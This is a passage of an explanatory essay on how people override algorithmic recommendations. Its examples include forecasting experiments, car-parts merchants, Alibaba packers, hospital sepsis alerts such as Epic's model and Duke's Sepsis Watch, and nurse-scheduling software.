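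The charity later adopted a tool designed with much less consultation. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes software that uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments about their deliveries, identify donors and recipients who cause repeated problems, and suggest corrections to driving directions. Before building it, the researchers interviewed three of the charity's organisers for half an hour each and paid them $30. One organiser said alerts about updated directions would be useful, and the finished tool drafts the updates. The charity has used it since May 2025 to process more than 1,200 comments. The organisers had less power than the participants in 2019, since the researchers came with a tool in mind, but the software does reflect at least one of their wishes. The interviews did not include the volunteers who write the comments.

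Recent research offers little firmer evidence on whether participation changes the systems that organisations deploy. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the food project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's output into line with local values, though that evidence comes from a simulation. It also warns that people tire of consultations that lead to nothing, and proposes comparing participatory systems with non-participatory ones, which the 2019 study did not do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 practitioners and found a gap between what the guidance recommends and what companies do.

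The published record probably also misses some of the cases where participation had the greatest effect. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes that feedback from the people affected can lead developers to abandon a system, but that such cases are hard to find because people seldom write about systems that were never built. If volunteers had persuaded the charity in 2018 that it needed another dispatcher instead of an algorithm, probably no one would have written a paper about it.

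## Forecasters, shop buyers and warehouse packers: overrides measured in accuracy, profit and time

People disagree about what a fair allocation is, so it is hard to measure whether a dispatcher improves on a ranking of food pantries. Businesses that forecast sales, stock shelves or pack parcels can judge an override by its effect on forecast error, profit or packing time. Some have run randomised experiments, which help show what would have happened if the employee had followed the software.

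### Small adjustments to a forecast

One argument for letting people change an algorithm's output is that they may otherwise refuse to use it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this by asking participants to predict 20 real high school students' percentile rankings on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more if their forecasts were accurate. They could use a statistical model based on the same nine facts, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

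Most participants had to decide in advance whether to use the model or only their own forecasts. The researchers varied how far those who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Permitted changes | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **First study (288 people in a laboratory)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
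| **Second study (816 people online)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People found permission to adjust a forecast by up to 2 percentiles almost as attractive as permission to adjust it by up to 10, although a change of 2 makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5. They seem to have wanted some control without caring much how large it was. On average, those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5, and those who could adjust by up to 2 moved them by only 1.3.

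In both studies, the groups that could make changes ended up with more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model. In the last round of a third study, with 818 people, participants who relied on their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance. If these error rates had applied in the first study, the average error would have been about 22.5 percentiles in the group where 32% chose an unchangeable model, and about 19.5 in the group where 76% chose an adjustable one. Almost all of that improvement would have come from more people using the model, rather than from their adjustments.

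In the same round, people who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked did less well, with forecasts off by 20.3 percentiles. They had chosen to use that method, but the researchers had randomised which kind of adjustment each person could choose, and the groups offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

The third study also measured satisfaction. In its first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or adjust it freely. Those who could not adjust it were the least satisfied, although they were more accurate than those who could adjust it freely. The two groups that could make adjustments were about equally satisfied. For the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that one possible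 reason is that people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.

An employer who can make a model compulsory could therefore get its accuracy without letting people adjust its forecasts. The experiments support limited adjustment where people are free to reject the tool, or where their dissatisfaction would cause trouble later. The same preference appears when the forecasts come from another person. Dietvorst and colleagues found that permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

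The participants, however, had no information that the model lacked. A teacher who knew that a student had been ill on the day of the test might have good reason to lower a forecast by 40 percentiles, but a limit of 10 would prevent her. The rule that let participants change half of the forecasts by any amount would suit her better, and it was nearly as popular as the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may reduce accuracy when forecasters know something important, and they call for research with professionals.

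### Later tests of adjustable forecasts

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task. They asked 280 people online to predict hourly demand for rental bicycles from the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles.

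Half of the conditions also included graphs of how the model worked, such as how its prediction changed with temperature. The graphs had no statistically significant effect on whether people chose the model. They may still have had a smaller effect, but control over the output clearly mattered more to acceptance than an explanation of it.

In this experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the predictions let people correct the model's shortcomings, but chance could also explain the result. About 165 people could see and change the predictions, so roughly 40% of them beat the model. Someone making small random changes would also beat it in nearly half of such short trials, because a few lucky changes are enough.

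Another replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, used participants from two online platforms and only partly confirmed that control over the output reduces aversion. It also tested a different kind of control, letting people choose the inputs and algorithm used to train the model. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had asked for something similar, to be able to remove irrelevant relatives from a family's score. They wanted to correct the score, whereas these experiments mainly concern willingness to use a model.

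### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Shop buyers often have information that the software lacks. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. The retailer's buyers, called merchants, could overrule these recommendations and keep a product on sale.

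The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores involved and followed the software's recommendation there, regardless of what the merchant wanted. The merchant's decision stood in the remaining stores. This let the researchers compare the profit from the same product under the two policies.

The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. The merchants did better than the software with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. For each product in each store, they gained about three times as much on growing products as they lost on the others, but the total was negative because most of the products were mature or declining.

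A growing product has a short sales history, so the software has little data to use. For example, a part for a recent car model may have sold poorly only because few of those cars have needed repairs yet, and a merchant who knows this can expect demand to rise. For a part for an old model, years of sales figures already reflect most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to come from habit or attachment.

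A manager who saw only the overall figure might have abolished overrides and lost what the merchants contributed on growing products. On these results, the retailer would have earned more by accepting overrides only for growing products than by accepting all or none of them.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment in the same trade, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied an inventory algorithm that calculated what to stock from sales forecasts. Merchants could change the forecasts but not the algorithm's stocking calculation. Their involvement raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with running the algorithm without them.

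The break-even formula for yes/no outputs does not fit forecasts, because a change to a number can be in the right direction but too large. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure turns out to be 90. A merchant who lowers the forecast to 85 halves the error, from 10 to 5, but one who lowers it to 75 increases it to 15. In general, if *ε* is the forecast's error and *η* is the merchant's change, the squared error changes by

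(*ε* + *η*)² − *ε*² = *η*² + 2*εη*

This is negative, meaning that the change helps, only if *η* goes in the opposite direction to the error and is less than twice its size. In their web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive the equivalent condition for many products at once. Leaving aside any constant bias, changes to forecasts improve accuracy only if

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*)

The left side measures how much the merchants' changes tend to offset the software's errors, and the right side reflects the noise that the changes add. So merchants with useful knowledge can still make forecasts worse if their changes are too erratic. In this experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance of the errors but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, a net reduction of about 1,770.

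The improvement was uneven. For growing products, the merchants' changes reduced the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35, on a scale adjusted for the number of stores. For established products, they made almost no difference (2.26 and 2.25). The top fifth of products by gross margin earned accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit. Changes to some low-earning products slightly reduced profit.

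How often merchants overrode forecasts was a poor guide to where overrides were useful. They changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones. Their changes to the high-margin products were larger, averaging 17% compared with 13%, perhaps because they took more care where more money was at stake.

Accuracy was also an imperfect guide to profit. For products from large suppliers, the merchants' changes raised profit, although the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. A small forecast error on a profitable product can cost more than a larger one on a cheap product, and an average of forecast errors doesn't reflect that difference.

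One possible conclusion from the two experiments is that merchants should correct the inputs and leave the decision to the software. This makes sense, since a merchant may know that demand will rise but not be good at calculating how much stock to order. Flicker's method, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2026), divides the work in a similar way. Managers estimate what they will sell, and the method corrects their estimates for bias and calculates the order. Across eight experiments, it did better than both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms.

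But the two retail experiments differed in other ways. In the first, merchants responded to recommendations to remove products, so attachment to particular products would have pushed their overrides toward keeping them. In the second, merchants could raise or lower a forecast. A fair comparison would need to let some merchants change the inputs and others change the decisions for the same products, and neither experiment did this.

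### Packers who took a bigger box

At warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, packers received software instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order. The instructions were designed to minimize wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from them for 5.8% of packages. Usually they switched to a larger box, which took extra time. It also increased material costs and environmental harm, according to the Kellogg School's summary of the study.

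Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes packers found a better solution because they had information the software lacked. They might see, for instance, that an awkwardly shaped item would not fit despite its recorded dimensions. In other cases the instructions were workable, but packers found them too complicated to follow exactly or did not want to follow them. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes.

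The researchers addressed the second kind by changing the software, although a firm could instead treat it as disobedience and train or discipline the packers. The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages packers would switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm recommended a larger box for those packages from the start.

This can save time even if the original instruction was best for a perfect packer. Suppose a tight box takes 60 seconds if the packer sticks with it, but 100 seconds if she tries it, gives up and fetches a larger one. Starting with the larger box takes 70 seconds. The tight box is faster on average only if she gives up less than a quarter of the time. At a switching rate of 5.8%, it takes about 62 seconds on average, so the firm should keep recommending it. At 29.5%, it takes about 72 seconds, so the larger box is the better recommendation.

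In a large field experiment, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the packages that the researchers targeted, the new algorithm reduced the rate at which packers switched boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, with the savings on time outweighing the cost of larger boxes.

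The fall in packing time matters more than the fall in switching because it shows that the change was useful. Switching could have fallen without any benefit to the company, since a packer who would have taken the larger box anyway no longer counts as overriding the recommendation. Packers still switched for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so the new algorithm either chose the wrong size for many of them or missed other reasons for switching.

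*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2026) treats the problem more generally. An algorithm's best recommendation for someone who will always follow it may be a bad one for someone who will follow it only sometimes. Designing for real users therefore requires an estimate of how they respond to recommendations, and records of past overrides are an obvious source.

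### What compliance hides

The software accounted for the space in the box but not the effort of filling it. The researchers discovered this from the pattern of packers' departures from its suggestions in the warehouse's records, so no packer had to submit a complaint or attend a workshop.

If Alibaba had forced packers to use the recommended boxes, the overrides would have disappeared from the records and the delays would have looked like slow work. In Allegheny County, supervisors who approved investigations because they feared overriding the tool too often could also have left no record of their disagreement. Managers who push for compliance may get better-looking figures but lose the evidence that something is wrong with the recommendations.

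Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) relays a Business Insider report, based on internal documents and messages, about Amazon software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and tells managers which workers to move. Managers have overridden it, switched it off or found ways around it, and the company plans stricter enforcement. The report does not establish whether the managers or the software made better staffing decisions. Amazon could learn from the overrides by checking whether they cluster around particular tasks or times of day. It will learn much less from managers who switch the software off, since they leave no record of which moves they objected to.

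Some overrides protect a firm from obvious malfunctions. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone able to intervene would have recognised these prices as wrong, but most overrides are harder to judge.

### Which overrides are mistakes

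In many settings, a large share of overrides make things worse. *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 business forecasts from six earlier studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than random overrides would have.

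In the combined forecasting data, upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially if they were large. Optimism could explain this, since people who sell products have reasons to hope for high sales and probably need specific bad news before they cut a forecast sharply. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found a similar tendency in store managers, who inflated the quantities their ordering software recommended. They also delayed recommended orders and placed orders when the software recommended none.

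The study attributes such behaviour to bias, but the timing could have practical causes. A manager might delay an order because nobody is free to unload it on Monday. The special issue's introduction cites earlier research in which users departed from recommendations because they thought the software left out relevant costs or information. The software is probably missing something if managers with the same delivery schedule all delay orders on the same days, but if only one manager does so among colleagues in similar stores, the cause is more likely her own habits.

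The quality of an override can also depend on whose interests it serves. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes research at a large retailer where managers could overrule a model that recommended which products to stock. As with the car parts, their judgment helped most when there was little historical data or conditions were uncertain. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Only 7% of the managers' overrides for its own stores rejected a product the model recommended, compared with 37% for independent stores, in line with the owners' preferences. The rejections for independent stores were worse decisions because the products would often have sold.

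The managers were probably giving in to the owners of independent stores, since they are unlikely to have known so much more about the weaknesses of products there. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary by one of the researchers, blames pressure from stakeholders and badly aligned incentives. But if the owners had to pay for unsold stock, they may have been right to refuse a risk that looked attractive to the retailer. In that case, the model's objective differed from the owners' goal.

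People also have trouble telling when their own knowledge should count. Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), summarised in the same introduction, found that people tend to take a fixed average of the algorithm's forecast and their own. For example, if the software forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shopkeeper expects 140, she might order 120. If she expects more because of a festival that the software has no data on, 120 may well be too few. If the software already accounts for the festival, or she just has a good feeling about sales, she would do better to order 100.

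Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by telling people which inputs the algorithm used. The shopkeeper could then check whether the festival was among them. A list of inputs can help people depart from the algorithm in the right cases, which this experiment measured, without making them more willing to use it. The result is therefore compatible with the bicycle experiment, which measured willingness to use the model at all and found that graphs of its workings made little difference. Allegheny County withheld such a list from its hotline workers.

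In Wang and colleagues' (2025) field experiment on loan applications, also summarised there, people and algorithms working together made better decisions than either did alone. The benefit was larger when the evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's assessment as a reason to overrule it. A colleague can check such an inconsistency, but not an evaluator's mere dislike of the result.

None of these clues can establish whether a particular override was right. If a merchant keeps a part on the shelf and it sells slowly, the sales figures do not show what the store would have earned without it. The car parts retailer could estimate this because it had followed the software in a random 15% of stores. That meant removing some growing products that the merchants had good reason to keep, so the retailer lost some sales to find out when to trust them.

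## Hospital alerts: nurses and doctors who disagree with the software

A hospital could hardly overrule its staff at random to test their judgment, as the car parts retailer did, because a nurse may be objecting to a treatment that would harm a patient. The studies in this section therefore mostly compare alerts with later diagnoses, compare care before and after a hospital started using a tool, or interview staff.

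Most of these alerts concern sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure have many other causes. Prediction software reads each patient's electronic record, recalculates a risk score every few minutes or every hour, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

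### What happens after an alert

The alert may go to a bedside nurse, a doctor, the charge nurse who runs the shift, or a team elsewhere in the building, depending on the hospital. A protocol then sets out what staff should do, usually including a "bundle" of steps to complete within three hours, such as giving antibiotics, taking a blood culture and measuring blood lactate.

Departing from the protocol is harder than dismissing an alert on a screen, which may take only a click and a reason chosen from a list. Scientific American's February 2026 article *AI enters the exam room* describes what happened to Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might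 end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss a specific case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. Yet Hart's judgment prevailed only because someone with more authority happened to be listening. Some bills and union contracts aim to protect clinicians who refuse as Hart did.

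A doctor who doubts an alert can still order the blood culture, which satisfies part of the protocol and postpones the argument. Such orders can distort measurements of the software's accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics around the time the patient's organs began to fail. If a false alarm prompts both steps, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new software arrived.

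Hospitals have good reasons for wanting consistency. In the months before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced new software, only 51% of its emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. A strict protocol might have helped some of the other 49%, though it might also have harmed Hart's patient.

### A model from a vendor

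Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic built the model from the records of 405,000 patient encounters and did not publish how it worked, so the staff who received its alerts had little chance to shape or examine it. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

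University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used proprietary model for predicting sepsis on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of those 843, so staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one who could have been treated sooner because of the software.

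Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains why their study found a lower AUC. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan researchers left out alerts that came after clinicians had intervened.

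Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. But that threshold would also have missed more cases. The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

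Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the health systems, they chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

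| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for the model to score reliably | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same 60% threshold, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Local testing also matters because results differed between health systems. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed many more patients.

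The last row of the table qualifies the 60% figure. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before that result was available. If those patients were counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

At Michigan, the new version caught a larger share of sepsis cases than the first had in 2021, but almost the same proportion of flagged patients had sepsis (13% and 12%). The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a much better model can still produce mostly false alarms if a hospital uses the improvement to catch more patients. The 2026 study did not measure whether patients survived more often.

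### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many false or useless alerts that they start dismissing them without checking. Epic's newer model can still cause it, because the software rescores patients every 15 minutes and the same patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

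Suppose that 13% of sepsis alerts are right, and a nurse dismisses all of them unread. By the definition used for other tools, 87% of her overrides are corrective, so her record looks excellent even though she has ignored every correct alert. Her policy would be sensible only if missing a case were less than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary check, which hardly anyone would accept for a condition that kills.

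A tired nurse's dismissals reveal very little about her patients. If she dismisses 95% of false alerts and 90% of correct ones, her dismissal lowers a patient's chance of sepsis only from 13% to 12.4%. If a colleague with time to check dismisses 80% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones, the chance falls to 1.8%. The hospital's records show the same entry for both nurses' dismissals. Alibaba could learn from its packers' overrides partly because they were rare, but a developer who trained a sepsis model on the tired nurse's dismissals would be using data that mostly reflected her workload.

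One partial remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Requiring staff to respond to every alert takes time they could spend on other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Mitchell's figure is an estimate, and Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. But even if half of the alerts are right, a far better rate than Epic's sepsis model achieves, nurses still spend time on the other half.

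Staff can sometimes get a tool removed. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, asked for a formal discussion before the rollout. She says managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. She also says they promoted it for detecting strokes, although it did not measure early signs such as slurred speech. The alerts were vague, and by her account nurses noticed patients deteriorating before the device sent an alert. The hospital dropped it after about a year and says the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

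### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

An earlier warning system at Duke University Hospital had caused alert fatigue among staff without improving patients' outcomes. In 2015 a group of frontline clinicians proposed a new approach to sepsis, which became Sepsis Watch. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* how they built it with nurses and doctors over more than two years.

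The clinicians decided that the alerts should go to a rapid response nurse, who covers emergencies throughout the hospital, rather than to busy emergency staff. The nurse reviewed the patient's record and phoned the emergency doctor, and the patient went on the treatment list only if the doctor agreed. The team set the threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour. The department had roughly 200 visits a day, and on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk.

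Before the launch in November 2018, the software ran silently for three months while clinical leaders checked 50 high-risk cases. Nurses' feedback continued to change the system after launch. They had been phoning a charge nurse about treatments that were already due, but calling the patient's own nurse worked better, so the team changed the procedure. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. A small hospital could hardly spare that much staff time for every tool it uses.

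*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after Sepsis Watch launched. The nurses generally thought the software was accurate and improved care, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered a blood culture, he would get a Sepsis Watch call within the hour, although he had ordered the test because he was already considering an infection. The designers had included such orders in the model because the orders improved its predictions. Another doctor described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow".

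Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the system, but only one of the seven doctors had. That may explain some of the difference, but so may the division of work, since the nurses used the app and the doctors took the calls. The nurses also received data on the programme's successes, and several doctors asked for similar feedback on cases they had missed.

The nurses had to work out how to make these calls. One said she opened with the patient's symptoms and the tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that she had read the record and was not making "a cold call". Some early calls went badly because doctors feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Doctors can still overrule the software, but a nurse's call makes the disagreement harder to forget and perhaps easier to prove.

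In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for the tact and emotional effort nurses put into restoring their relations with doctors after the software disrupted them. The hospital could easily overlook this work. The nurses were raising possible diagnoses with doctors who outranked them, about patients the nurses had never seen, according to Royer's (2020) summary of the paper. Nurses had a real say in the app's design, but the design process didn't reveal how much diplomacy they would need to use it.

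Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. But Sendak and colleagues published treatment and death figures only from before the launch, so their study cannot confirm this. Elish and Watkins also wondered whether the nurses' calls helped by reminding doctors about sepsis, regardless of what the software predicted.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), which studied a different model, gives some support to both explanations. After two emergency departments introduced the model, completion of the treatment bundle rose by 5 percentage points and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported telling a doctor about their concern. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and nurses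 may have called about the patients who looked most ill. A trial in which nurses made reminder calls with and without the model's scores could separate the effect of the software from that of the calls.

Many developers have consulted nurses less than Duke did. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he first staffed his team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a similar complaint about AI companies in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, an interview with Hagland (2026). He is optimistic about sepsis models, which can detect a pulse that rises slowly over six hours, before it sets off an ordinary alarm. But he wants any redesign of triage to involve a triage nurse as well as a nurse who specialises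 in software, because only the triage nurse knows what it is like to get an alert while assessing a patient.

### Accepting part of the advice

Hart objected to the fluids but did not dispute that his patient needed urgent treatment. A button for accepting or rejecting the sepsis alert would not have let him express both views.

Such partial disagreement was common in an experiment reported in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-four intensive care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from real case records. For three of the patients, software recommended doses of fluids and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers picked cases where the software disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

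| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed it completely or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

One of the negotiators thought the recommended vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the software choose the exact amount of fluid, as "one less decision" to make. Unlike among the counsellors who used CORE-MI, seniority was not clearly linked to willingness to argue with the software among these clinicians. The two clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were both senior doctors.

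Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the software in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice and 33% when they did not. Explanations made them rate the software as more useful but hardly changed how often they agreed with it. The advice seemed to move them away from the treatment most senior doctors chose, which they matched in 50% of cases with the software and 63% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. When they departed from that majority, they usually did not fully follow the software either.

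A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would misrecord many of these decisions. If the clinician who wanted to delay the vasopressor clicked "accept", the patient might get it too early. If she clicked "reject", the developers would think she opposed the treatment when she disagreed only about its timing. Error and override rates calculated from such clicks would be unreliable. A better design would let her respond separately to each drug, its dose and its timing.

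It could also let her postpone the decision. Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. One said he would settle a disagreement with the software about fluids this way. An "I'll check first" option would fit that habit better than a forced choice, provided someone followed up.

Some advice needs to be less precise. The software had grouped past fluid doses into five levels, and because most patients had received little fluid in any four-hour period, its middle level was only 75 ml. "To me that's like sprinkling water on her," one clinician said. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the software recommend a general strategy, such as fluids without vasopressors, unless there is evidence that the exact dose affects survival.

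Partly accepting a recommendation can go wrong too. The software had estimated the value of 25 combinations of the two treatments, and a clinician who combines half of the software's plan with half of her own ends up with a third plan, which may be worse than either. The software could also show its estimate for the compromise so that she could see what she was giving up, although that estimate might also be wrong.

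The study could not measure whether negotiation improved care, because the cases had no known right answer, the clinicians could not examine the patients, and nobody received the treatments the clinicians chose. Testing this on a ward would be difficult because each doctor might follow a different part of the advice, so a trial would measure the doctors' choices along with the software. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a related problem in which clinicians want evidence from trials before they trust a tool, but a trial can produce little evidence unless they use it.

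### Schedules that nurses could not change

Hospital software also makes decisions about nurses. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work, after spending a week looking for someone on the staff who could override the scheduling system. Wells and Park wrote the November report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and their research included focus groups. Susan's story illustrates a problem but cannot show how many hospitals have it.

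Named nurses have made similar complaints about Timpani, a scheduling tool that the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the software company Palantir. About 130 of HCA's 190 locations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a blog post summarising a Wired investigation. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and got different ones more than half the time. She also said that on some recent shifts all four of her colleagues were inexperienced, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients to guide them. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also reports complaints about staffing and ignored preferences at several locations. In El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados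 Unidos* (2026), nurses who took part in the AI Now research said they had to work six shifts in a row because of scheduling software.

HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. This and the nurses' accounts could both be true. The leaders are the tool's end users and the nurses are its decision subjects, so a leader's power to override a schedule helps a nurse only if she can find that leader and get an answer. Nurses at HCA can evidently appeal, because they told Wired that they now spend more time appealing schedules and trading shifts. Judging how well appeals work would require knowing how often leaders change a schedule after a nurse objects, and how long that takes.

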